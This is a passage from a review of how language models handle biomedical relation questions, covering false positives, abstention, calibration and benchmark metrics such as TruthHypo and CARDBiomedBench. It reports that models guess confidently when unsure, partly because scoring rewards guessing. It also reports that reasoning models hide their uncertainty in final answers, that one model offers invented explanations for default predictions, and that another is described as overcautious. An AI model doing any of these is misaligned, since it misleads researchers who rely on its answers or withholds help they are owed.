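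| Literature | With balanced labels, the original model still leans toward yes, and the one with more null results in pre-training leans less |
| Wording | The model says yes to "related?" and also yes to "unrelated?" for the same pair |
| Context without evidence | The lean is strong with definitions or an irrelevant abstract and mostly disappears with a relevant one |

The labels and the context need testing together as well as separately, because Bayes' rule predicts that the labels will matter most when the context is least informative. On present evidence, this combination is the most likely main cause of the frequent yes answers. The clearest sign of it would be a copy of the model that answers no to nearly everything when given only definitions but still answers correctly when given a real abstract.

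Removing the bias toward "yes" would not by itself make the model useful for discovery, because a copy trained on balanced labels might still answer "yes" for half the related pairs and half the negative ones. The experiment would therefore also have to check whether each copy gives related pairs a higher probability of "yes" than negative pairs.

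## What do "maybe" and contradictory answers tell us?

BioGPT gave no confident answer to about 40% of the relation questions. Tyagin and Safro's figure combines "maybe" answers with answers that said both yes and no, and such answers can have several different causes. The figure alone therefore doesn't show whether the unclear answers reflect caution. If they fell on the pairs the model had learned least about, its remaining answers would deserve more trust.

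### Four reasons for a missing answer

A model abstains when it does not commit to an answer. Its output may state this explicitly, or it may be an answer that the test counts as an abstention.

In PubMedQA, "maybe" records mixed evidence, not an abstention. Jin and colleagues used the label when a paper described some conditions under which the answer was yes and others under which it was no, or when a question asked about several treatments or diseases and the answer differed between them. If a study found no significant difference, they used "no". A drug that helps one group of patients and not another is still related to their disease, so a researcher who discards "maybe" answers loses real relations.

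A model may also lack information about a published relation because its training left no usable trace of it. Or nobody may know the answer. Finally, the output may be malformed. A model that writes one token at a time can print "yes" and later "no", and a program that searches for both words will find both.

| What lies behind the non-answer | What it says about the pair | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
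| Mixed evidence in a study | The relation holds under some conditions | Keep it as a qualified yes |
| The model's ignorance | Nothing | Look the pair up elsewhere |
| An open question | Nobody has settled it | Look for indirect evidence |
| A failure of output format | Nothing | Ask again with a stricter format |

Abstention is useful when it indicates that the model lacks the answer, because it marks responses that would otherwise be guesses. Saying that a question is still open doesn't help much in discovery, where every pair worth asking about is open. A model that replied "nobody knows" to all of them would be right each time without narrowing the researcher's list. The researcher needs some indication of which open questions have more indirect evidence behind them.

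Mixed evidence in the context can't explain BioGPT's "maybe" answers, because the context contained two definitions and no study. The model may lack information about the pair, or the unfamiliar input may have produced "maybe" regardless of the pair.

### When leaving questions out helps

Selective answering means answering only some of the questions. It is measured by coverage, which is the share of questions answered, and by the error rate among those answers. Dropping the unclear answers always lowers coverage, but whether it also lowers the error rate depends on which questions are dropped.

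In a hypothetical example, a model would answer 60 of 100 relation questions correctly if it had to answer them all, but it abstains from 40.

| Which 40 questions drop out | Right answers lost | Right among the 60 answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder than average | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| A random selection | 24 | 36 | 60% |
| Easier than average | 28 | 32 | 53% |

With random abstention, the model is exactly as reliable as before and answers fewer questions. In general, if c is coverage, A the accuracy on answered questions, D the accuracy the model would have had on the dropped ones, and a its accuracy on all of them, then

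$$A - a = (1 - c)(A - D)$$

so abstaining helps only if A is larger than D. Nobody has reported D for BioGPT. To find it, a researcher would take the pairs with unclear answers, force a choice by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and check whether those forced answers were worse than the confident ones. There is little room for them to be much worse, since the confident answers were probably right only about half the time.

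Confidence scores for each answer allow finer control. The user first accepts only the most confident answers, then lowers the cutoff step by step and plots the error rate against coverage. If the score is informative, the error rate starts low and rises as coverage grows; otherwise, the curve is flat.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured several points on such a curve, using 500 general-knowledge questions and 12 versions of small open models. For each answer, Moon asked the model in a fresh chat whether the answer was correct, recorded the probability it gave to "correct", and adjusted this probability using questions with known answers. A separate program then accepted only answers whose adjusted probability exceeded a cutoff. The table gives averages over the 12 versions, and the error rate in its first row is calculated from Moon's published scores.

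| Cutoff | Coverage | Error rate among answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | about 53% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 11% |

So these models did produce a usable signal, though only by leaving many questions unanswered. The signal also transferred poorly between question sets. When Moon made the adjustment on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program answered 29% of the questions at the 0.75 cutoff, and fewer than three quarters of those answers were right. A researcher who tunes a cutoff on well-known biomedical relations and then applies it to unrecorded ones is making a similar, and probably larger, jump.

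### Calibration and where confidence comes from

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. For a model, the same requirement is that, for every level of confidence q,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

Calibration is useful but doesn't make a model useful by itself. On a test where half the pairs are related, a model that gives every pair a 50% chance of being related is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones. A model that ranks pairs well but gives probabilities that are all too high is easier to fix, because a researcher can use a set of known pairs to correct the probabilities without changing the ranking.

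There are three common ways to get a confidence score. The most direct is to read the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. For a relation question this can be a single number, the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Longer replies are harder to score. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models to answer from documents or to say "I don't know", averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply:

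$$c = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

where x is the input and the o's are the T tokens of the reply. An average like this can hide the one word that matters. In a ten-token reply where "yes" has a probability of 0.55 and the other nine tokens have 0.99, the score is about 0.95.

Later training can also make token probabilities less reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pre-training, but less well after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own outputs.

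A second way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any chatbot, but the numbers may barely vary. In Moon's study, the models' stated confidence was always so close to certainty that it did little to help separate right answers from wrong ones.

The third way is to ask the same question several times, or in several wordings, and count how often the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues note that inconsistent answers to related questions can help detect fabricated statements. For relation questions, though, agreement can mislead, because a model that answers yes to everything is perfectly consistent.

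Asking the opposite question exposes this. A coherent model should satisfy

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“related?”}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“unrelated?”}) = 1$$

Suppose, for example, that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether a pair is related and 0.8 when asked whether it is unrelated. Consistent answers would add up to 1, but these add up to 1.7, so most of the apparent confidence comes from a preference for the word "yes". The first answer implies a 90% chance that the pair is related, and the second implies 20%. Averaging them gives 55%, which removes much of the preference and leaves almost no evidence of a relation. A contradiction between two separate replies is therefore more informative than a yes and a no in the same reply, which may only mean that the model kept writing.

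Models have failed checks of this kind. In Braun's test with legal texts, all five models answered "no" to the "Do you disagree" wording less often than they should have, given their answers to the neutral wording. An equivalent test would be easy to run on a biomedical model because it needs no answer key, so it also works on pairs that nobody has studied.

### Biomedical tests that invite abstention

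BioGPT had no instruction to abstain, and its training had given "maybe" another meaning. Two biomedical experiments gave newer models an explicit way out.

*CARDBiomedBench* (Bianchi, Willey and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions about neurodegenerative diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. Experts wrote 80 questions, and the researchers turned half of them into templates, which they filled with data from drug and genetics databases to produce most of the benchmark's 68,000 question-and-answer pairs. They tested the models on a sample of about 10,000 and told them to abstain when unsure. Another language model graded the replies.

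They reported two scores. The Response Quality Rate is the proportion of correct answers among "all responses provided by the model". The Safety Rate is the number of abstentions divided by the total of abstentions and wrong answers. They found that no model did well on both, and described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as overcautious and GPT-4o as inaccurate and unsafe.

It is unclear from the first score's definition whether an abstention counts as a response, so we can't tell whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet's caution helped. If abstentions count, then out of 100 questions it answered 25 correctly, got 18 wrong and abstained from 57 (76% of the 75 it didn't get right). That means it was right on 58% of the 43 questions it answered. If abstentions don't count, it was right on only 25% of the questions it answered.

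| Model | Response Quality Rate | Safety Rate | Accuracy on answered questions if abstentions count as responses | The same if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 76% | 58% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 73% | 46% | 19% |
| Perplexity's model | 41% | 38% | 53% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 31% | 46% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most reliable answers of these four models on the first reading, but less reliable answers than GPT-4o on the second. A published count of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions would show which reading is right.

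The Safety Rate can't settle this, because it rises with any abstention. If a model that would get 40% of the questions right abstained at random from half of all questions, its Safety Rate would be 62.5%. A program that abstained from every question would score 100%.

Many of these questions also ask for a specific figure, such as the frequency of a genetic variant or a p-value from a particular analysis. Bianchi and colleagues attribute most failures to models' inability to look up data or carry out such calculations. A model should clearly abstain when it has no access to the number. When it should abstain from a relation question is less clear, since the user may want an educated guess.

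The other experiment is closer to hypothesis generation. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) gave five models lists of genes and asked them to name the biological process that the genes in each list shared. They also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 1. If a model found no prominent process, it was to call the list a "System of unrelated proteins" and give a score of 0. The full prompt appears in a 2024 preprint of the study.

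Researchers built three gene lists for each of 100 processes in the Gene Ontology, a curated database of gene functions. One list contained the real genes, one was half real and half random, and one was entirely random. The random lists work like negative pairs, since a model that reports a shared process in one of them has most likely invented it.

GPT-4 assigned zero confidence to 87% of the random lists and medium or high confidence to 96% of the real ones. The other four models (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2) wrongly assigned confidence to random lists. For comparison, Hu and colleagues ran the standard statistical method, which looks for known gene sets that overlap with the list more than expected by chance. It found nothing significant in 73% of the random lists, so GPT-4 rejected more of them than the standard method did.

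GPT-3.5 was about as good as GPT-4 at naming the real lists, so a test with only real lists would have missed the difference that matters most for discovery. The comparison also shows that a capable enough language model can decline to find a connection when the prompt offers that option. BioGPT's behavior is therefore not common to all language models.

The 87% doesn't carry over directly to relation questions, because a list of many genes gives a model many chances to detect that nothing fits, while a relation question offers only one pair. The scores also weren't probabilities. They clustered around a few values, and Hu and colleagues set the boundaries after seeing the clusters, so 0.85 counted as medium confidence and anything below 0.82 as low. Among GPT-4's answers, higher scores did go with better matches to the curated name, so the scores were useful for ranking.

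On 300 gene clusters from real experiments, GPT-4 proposed names for 135 (45%) and gave zero confidence to the rest. These clusters had no answer key, so the error rate among the 135 is unknown. Human reviewers could verify 88% of 403 sentences that GPT-4 wrote to support its names for 20 of the clusters. That is reassuring about the details, but it doesn't measure how often the names were right.

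### Questions without the evidence to answer them

BioGPT's relation questions lacked the abstract that would have answered them. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a much larger scale, with 20 models and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They distinguish questions with no known answer from questions that lack necessary context. To create some of the second kind, they deleted everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems.

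The models were much better at abstaining on questions with no known answer than on questions that looked normal but lacked information. Some came close to abstaining every time on one dataset of the first kind, while some almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions of the second kind. A relation question with two definitions as its context probably resembles the second kind, because nothing in its wording shows that the evidence is missing.

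Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that training to reason at length made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. The reasoning models often filled in the missing information themselves, and their intermediate reasoning expressed more uncertainty than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models had internal signs of whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain.

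These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a small language model judged their replies, agreeing with human labels 88% of the time, so the exact rates are unlikely to hold for the models of late 2026. The gap between the reasoning and the final answer is still a good reason to examine more than the printed answer, as with BioGPT. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without causing many needless refusals, but they doubt that it improves how models reason about uncertainty.

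### Do scoring rules teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues argue that models answer when they should abstain because most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Developers who select models by such scores will therefore favor the ones that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

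PubMedQA rewards guessing even more strongly. On its expert-labeled questions, a model with no information would score about 55% by always answering yes and about 11% by always answering maybe, which gives a developer trying to raise accuracy a reason to favor yes.

Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

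$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs three points, and at 0.9 it costs nine. A laboratory could set t from its own costs, choosing a high value if a failed experiment is expensive.

Some evidence supports the diagnosis. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models through its training stages and found that abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But scoring may not be the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes the problem to human raters, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and whose ratings teach models the same preference. Changing the benchmarks would not remove this effect.

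The argument also fits chatbots better than it fits BioGPT. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned BioGPT to predict the label, which rewards accurate probabilities. The program guesses only afterwards, when it prints the most probable word and discards its probability.

The remedy has held up less well than the diagnosis. Moon tested it on the small open models and found that the stated threshold had little effect compared with a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, adding this line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by less than one percentage point with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

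This caution applies to any test that lets a model abstain, including LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions with "insufficient information" among the possible answers. A high abstention rate may show only that the model responded to the wording. Evaluators also need to check that the model abstains on the right questions, which for relation questions means comparing its accuracy with and without the questions it abstained on.

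Larger models seem to respond to the threshold somewhat better. Moon reports that in a 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a program that always abstained, so they were still giving too many wrong answers.

Training might teach models to adapt their abstentions to a target in the prompt, which instructions alone can't do. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for this and notes that an earlier attempt failed to produce different behavior for different targets. The result can be brittle. In Moon's own attempts, one model that had learned to abstain from 99% of questions at the 0.75 threshold answered more than 90% of them once the prompt also asked it to keep its reply to a few words.

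For screening concept pairs, it is therefore safer to record a probability for every pair and apply the cutoff in a separate program. The program applies the same cutoff to every pair, and the researcher can change it without querying the model again. The cutoff still needs to be tested on pairs similar to those under study, including enough negative pairs to measure how many false positives it produces.

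## Do newer and larger models still call unrelated pairs related?

BioGPT's tendency to answer yes may not carry over to later models. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest test of later models, a benchmark called TruthHypo built from 2,024 pairs of biomedical concepts. When the four models in the study answered from memory, the weakest called about 95% of the negative pairs related and the strongest about 20%. Tests of other models give equally varied results, partly because some negative pairs are much harder to reject than others.

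### How TruthHypo works

Xiong and colleagues took their pairs from PubTator 3.0, a knowledge graph of relations extracted from scientific articles. They split the graph by date, using relations in papers from before 2023 as the "seen" part and relations in papers published from 2024 onward as the test part. They removed any test pair already linked in the seen part and kept only relations that more than one article reported. For each type of pair, they added negative pairs, which have no direct relation in the graph.

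| Type of pair | Related | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and gene | 806 | 403 | 1,209 |
| Disease and gene | 179 | 89 | 268 |
| Gene and gene | 365 | 182 | 547 |
| All | 1,350 | 674 | 2,024 |

This is a time split, because the models' training data end before 2024. Papers from 2023 fall in a small gap between the two parts, so a relation first reported in 2023 and again in 2024 could be in both the training and the test data. That would inflate recall, but it would not affect the answers to negative pairs.

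The prompt describes the model as a scientist whose task is to generate a hypothesis. It contains the question "Can we hypothesize the potential relation between" the two concepts, gives the type, name and database code of each, and lists three permitted answers. For a chemical and a gene, these are a positive correlation, a negative correlation and no relation. The model must reason step by step before answering. Below, either of the two answers that assert a relation counts as a yes.

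It is easier to answer no to this question than to the one Tyagin and Safro put to BioGPT, because "no_relation" is on the list. The list also leaves out "maybe", which accounted for some of BioGPT's unclear answers. But asking for a hypothesis suggests that there is a relation to find, and two of the three options are relations. A program that chose at random would call 67% of the negative pairs related.

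### From precision and recall to false positives

Xiong and colleagues report precision and recall but not the false-positive rate, which has to be worked out from the number of pairs. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, had a recall of 69.63% from memory, which is 940 of the 1,350 related pairs. Its precision was 87.60%, so those 940 were 87.60% of all its yes answers, and it must have said yes 1,073 times. The other 133 yes answers went to negative pairs. Dividing 133 by 674 gives a false-positive rate of 19.7%. In general, with precision P and recall R,

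$$\text{false-positive rate} = R \times \frac{1-P}{P} \times \frac{\text{related pairs}}{\text{negative pairs}}$$

For each of the four models, the last column of the table subtracts the false-positive rate from recall. The difference is zero for a program that labels every pair related or labels pairs at random, so it measures how well a model separates related pairs from unrelated ones.

| From memory | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference, in points |
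|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 98% | 95% | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74% | 87% | 60% | 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 84% | 41% | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 70% | 20% | 50 |

Llama-3.1-8B has about 23 times as many parameters as BioGPT, but it still labeled nearly every pair as related. An explicit "no relation" option and step-by-step reasoning did not prevent this. Llama-3.1-70B did much better than the 8B model, and GPT-4o did much better than GPT-4o-mini.

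Some of the improvement comes from calling fewer pairs related, whether or not they are. GPT-4o's false-positive rate was 21 points lower than GPT-4o-mini's, but its recall was also 14 points lower, and it missed three in ten of the real relations. Overall, it was only slightly better at separating related pairs from unrelated ones.

Some of GPT-4o's 133 false positives could be real but unrecorded relations, but these are unlikely to account for the 643 from Llama-3.1-8B, which rejected only 31 negative pairs. TruthHypo's two-to-one ratio of related to negative pairs also raises the precision figures.

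### An F1 score of 80 can mean almost nothing

Xiong and colleagues' main results table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Always answering yes on the chemical and gene pairs would give an F1 of 80.0, with 100% recall and 66.7% precision (806 of 1,209), so 80.0 is the baseline for judging any model's score.

| Chemical and gene pairs, from memory | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
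|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 66.7% | 100% | 80.0 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.6% | 98.5% | 80.2 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 72.8% | 80.7 | 15% |

The three F1 scores differ by less than one point, although GPT-4o rejected 85% of the negative pairs and Llama-3.1-8B only about 5%. F1 does not reflect this difference because its formula leaves out correct "no" answers. On gene-gene pairs, Llama-3.1-8B had a higher F1 than GPT-4o (79.2 vs. 71.6) but also a much higher false-positive rate (96% vs. 25%), so F1 ranks the two models in the wrong order for anyone worried about false positives.

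The average F1 scores in the same table are best ignored. The average listed for Llama-3.1-8B is 66.9, which is lower than any of its three scores for the separate types of pair, so it can't be their average.

Xiong and colleagues also report accuracy, which counts an answer as right only if it gives the correct kind of relation. GPT-4o was right on 1,251 pairs, or 61.8% of the total. Of these, 541 were negative pairs it correctly rejected, and 710 were related pairs for which it gave the right relation. Those 710 were 76% of the related pairs to which it answered yes, but only 66% of all its yes answers. So a researcher who relied on GPT-4o to determine whether a chemical raises or lowers a gene's activity would have been misled about one time in three, even on this favorable mix of pairs. Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 42.4% on chemical and gene pairs, against 39.5% for a program that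 always answered "negative correlation".

### What retrieved knowledge changed

Xiong and colleagues repeated the test in three settings, each of which gave the model added knowledge from before 2023. In the first, the model received chains of links that joined the two concepts in the seen part of the graph. In the second, it received 32 PubMed passages that a search program had picked by matching words, and in the third, it received both.

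| Added knowledge | Model | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph links | Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 92% | 72% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 90% | 77% | 16% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 80% | 21% |
| | GPT-4o | 87% | 85% | 25% |
| Literature | Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 97% | 89% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 90% | 61% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 92% | 54% |
| | GPT-4o | 91% | 64% | 13% |
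| Both | Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 87% | 78% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 83% | 83% | 33% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 91% | 38% |
| | GPT-4o | 87% | 89% | 28% |

Giving the two GPT models passages from the literature raised GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate from 41% to 54% and lowered GPT-4o's from 20% to 13%. Neither model became much better at telling related pairs from negative ones. GPT-4o-mini labeled more pairs in both groups as related, while GPT-4o labeled fewer in both, so its recall fell from 70% to 64%. The passages seem to have changed how readily each model labeled a pair as related more than its ability to distinguish the two groups. The study did not investigate why the effects differed.

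Graph links had a larger and more useful effect. Llama-3.1-70B's false-positive rate dropped from 60% to 16%, and its recall fell only from 87% to 77%. GPT-4o moved the other way on both counts, but its recall rose by 15 points and its false-positive rate by only 5. One possible reason is that negative pairs have fewer or longer chains between them, so that the chains themselves hint at the answer. Xiong and colleagues did not test this either. (They also propose a filter, KnowHD, which checks a model's reasoning against the graph and the literature.)

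These shifts are large enough that a model has no single false-positive rate. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 13% to 28% on the same 674 negative pairs, depending on what else was in the prompt.

### Drug interactions: some models say yes to everything, others no

*ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models, including a more recent one from Anthropic, on whether two approved drugs interact. Half the pairs had an interaction recorded in the DrugBank database, and half had no recorded interaction. The prompt for the two commercial models listed each drug's known targets, enzymes and transporters and asked for the probability of an interaction. A probability of at least 50% counted as a yes. The false-positive rates below are again derived from precision and recall, this time for 1,919 pairs of each kind.

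| Model | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 67% | 34% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 27% | 3% | 75% |

The ranking score, usually called AUC, is the chance that a related pair gets a higher probability than a negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The two models have similar AUCs, but GPT-4o answered yes for about half of all pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for about 15%. With a lower probability cutoff for yes, Claude would find more of the real interactions but also produce more false positives.

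Claude's low recall may also reflect the question, which asked about a "clinically significant" interaction. DrugBank records an interaction for about 31% of all possible pairs among the 1,900 drugs in the benchmark, and a strict reading of that phrase would exclude many of them. The test also did not use a time split. The interactions were already in the January 2025 edition of DrugBank, so they might have been in a model's training data.

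Liang and colleagues also tested 11 smaller open models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with five different prompts. Without further training, most models gave the same answer for nearly every pair, though which answer depended on the model. Given only the two drug names, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-2-13B answered yes for every interacting pair, while the three Gemma 3 models and Llama-3.2-3B answered yes for none. The ranking scores of all 11 models stayed between 45% and 58% with every prompt, so these answers carried almost no information.

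Changing the prompt could reverse a model's answers without making them much better. When Liang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B only the drugs' names, it answered yes for none of the interacting pairs. Adding facts about each drug raised that share to 86%, but the model's ranking score rose only from 49% to 53%. Qwen2.5-3B answered yes for every interacting pair when the prompt included the facts, but for none when example pairs and their answers replaced them.

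These results count against any general rule that language models tend to answer yes. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tended to answer no to yes-or-no questions when they lacked the relevant knowledge. They attribute this tendency mainly to the format of the prompt, and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to strengthen it. Like BioGPT, the small models seem to have a default answer, but it can be either yes or no.

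The problem also occurs outside language models. MKG-FENN, a conventional system that combines a knowledge graph with chemical data, labeled 99.96% of the pairs in Liang and colleagues' hardest test as interacting, and 50% of those labels were correct. Larger models did not always score higher. After Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on equal numbers of recorded and unrecorded pairs, its ranking score reached 78%, above both commercial models.

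### Negative pairs that look plausible

GPT-4o did far better in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (Mohan and Karaletsos, 2025), which asked it to explain how a drug works against a disease or to answer that no such mechanism exists. It offered a mechanism for 85% of 1,000 known treatments and, incorrectly, for 2% of 1,000 negative pairs. In half of the negative pairs, the drug was contraindicated for the disease, meaning that it could do harm. The other half had no direct link in a medical knowledge graph.

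The same model had a rate of 20% on TruthHypo, and several differences could account for the gap. Whether a drug treats a disease is a much narrower question than whether a chemical and a gene are related. The known treatments are also in textbooks, whereas TruthHypo's relations were new. Finally, the prompt included worked examples, one of which had "no mechanism" as its answer, so the model had an example of a negative answer to follow.

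In a second experiment, Mohan and Karaletsos made the negative cases harder. They told the model to suppose that researchers had observed a new interaction in certain patients, one that would connect a drug to a disease it doesn't normally treat. For example, a new interaction of the protein GABBR1 would make acamprosate, a drug for alcohol dependence, work against hypertension. For the negative cases, they reversed the direction of such an interaction. A chain of interactions still led from the drug to the disease, but the drug would no longer help and might make the disease worse.

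The table gives the results for the harder cases, where the new interaction started partway along the chain rather than at the drug.

| Model | Offered a mechanism when the drug would help | Offered one when it would not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 91% | 46% |
| o3 | 98% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 30% |

GPT-4o had rejected 98% of the ordinary negative pairs, but here it accepted more invalid mechanisms than valid ones. The other four models, all trained to reason at length before answering, did better but still accepted between 30% and 46% of the invalid ones. However, when the new interaction started at the drug, the newer o3 did worse than GPT-4o, accepting 31% of the invalid mechanisms compared with 7%.

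Many of the reasoning models' errors came from failing to recall the biology. When Mohan and Karaletsos put the relevant mechanisms in the prompt, o3's error rate on the harder invalid cases fell from 37% to 9% and o4-mini's fell from 30% to 3%. GPT-4o's rose to 78%, apparently because it accepted connected chains without accounting for the direction of the effects.

Literature-based discovery works by finding chains of concepts, so a researcher is more likely to ask about two concepts that some middle term already connects than about a random pair. Unrelated pairs chosen at random are often easy to dismiss, but on this evidence, models make the most false-positive errors on pairs connected by a middle term.

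Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, found that models also tended strongly to answer yes when tested on another kind of plausible negative. The study used 17 hypotheses that one condition causes another, drawn from an analysis of repeat emergency visits by patients with diabetes. Four clinicians judged 11 to be supported and six not. Five of the eight general models (Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral and Qwen) accepted all 11 supported hypotheses and five of the six unsupported ones. Each was right on 12 of the 17, one more than always answering yes would achieve. Llama-4-Maverick did best, with 14. GPT-4o was the exception to this tendency and missed nearly half of the supported hypotheses.

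With only six negative cases, one different answer changes the false-positive rate by 17 percentage points, so the exact rates mean little. Ahmed and colleagues also worded their prompt in a way that encouraged a yes. They told the model to imagine being a researcher who is "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis" and asked for three supporting papers if any existed. A neutral question might have produced more rejections, but they did not try one. However, an enthusiastic researcher might type a similar prompt.

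### Genes and proteins

A model can also give a mix of yes and no answers without basing them on the pair. PerturbQA is a set of questions about whether reducing the activity of one gene changes the activity of another in a particular type of cell. *Transferring Dense Response Contrasts to Distinguish Unseen Perturbations* (2026) examines AROMA, a model that explains its answers to these questions, and finds that 96.77% of its answers match what one would predict from the second gene alone. If a gene usually responded in the training data, AROMA predicted that the gene would respond, almost regardless of which gene the experimenters had suppressed.

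The model's explanations hid this. One training example concerned AAMP, which regulates cell migration, and AGPAT1, which helps make a fatty molecule. The explanation was that compensatory mechanisms keep AGPAT1 stable when AAMP is suppressed, though nothing established such a link. Another language model wrote the explanation, using a prompt that supplied the correct answer and told it to invoke compensation where evidence was missing. Comparison with the always-yes baseline would not reveal the problem, because the model's default answer differs from gene to gene. A test would have to include the same gene in both related and negative pairs and check whether the answers change.

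The evidence for proteins is more limited. *Reconstructing Biological Pathways by Applying Selective Incremental Learning* (2025) asked Llama-3.2-1B whether one protein regulates another "positively or negatively". The model nearly always gave the same answer and was right half the time. These results can't show how often the model would call unrelated proteins related, because the question presupposed that one protein regulates the other.

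### Does biomedical training help?

The few direct comparisons don't show that specialized training like BioGPT's gives a model an advantage over general models. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared LLaMA 2, a general model, with PMC-LLaMA, a version of LLaMA further trained on 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 medical textbooks. After both were fine-tuned on each task, LLaMA 2 did better on 10 of 12 datasets. On PubMedQA it reached 80.4%, compared with 76.8% for PMC-LLaMA and the 78.2% that Luo and colleagues had reported for BioGPT. These are older models, and the tasks involved reading and writing about supplied text or answering medical questions, not predicting new relations.

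*Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* compared models on drug pairs, a task close to judging whether two things are related. The medical model MedGemma-27B had a precision of 52%, a recall of 38% and an accuracy of 50%. GPT-4o-mini had 66%, 47% and 61%, and LLaMA3-70B had 61%, 62% and 60%. If about half the pairs interacted, as these figures suggest, MedGemma did no better than chance. A biomedical model therefore does not always judge pairs better than a general one. The three models differ in much more than their medical training, so MedGemma's lower scores are not evidence that such training does harm.

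Fine-tuning on the exact task can help. Llama-3.2-1B improved on drug interactions after fine-tuning on data that included negative examples, which biomedical literature mostly lacks.

### What is known about the newest models

No published test of the leading general models of late 2026 appears to include relation questions about unrelated pairs. The most recent commercial model in the tests above is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a false-positive rate of 3% on drug interactions. The closest evidence for later models comes from Igoe and colleagues, who gave hypotheses to GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5. Those models tended to doubt the hypotheses, but they could also draw on results from related experiments.

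Mraz, Curk and Zupan (2026), in *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, tested newer open models on a related task. They gave Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models an abstract and asked which relations it stated, with "None" as a permitted answer. The models often reported a specific mechanism, such as one substance increasing another, where human annotators had recorded only a general association. Some of these answers were defensible, and the paper includes an abstract whose text supports the models' reading. Asking about one pair at a time produced higher recall and lower precision than asking for all the relations in the abstract at once. A researcher who screens a long list pair by pair may therefore get more false positives than one who asks for several relations together, although nobody has shown that this holds when the model has no text to read from.

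Running TruthHypo on the newest models would not fully settle the question, because they were probably trained on the 2024 papers that its related pairs come from, so part of their recall would reflect memorization. *BioDisco* (2025), a system in which several language-model agents work together, reports high precision and recall on TruthHypo, but such scores depend on when the underlying model's training ended. The negative pairs are less affected, because few papers state that two concepts are unrelated. A new run could still measure the false-positive rate if it also included recent related pairs to check that the model was not answering no to everything.

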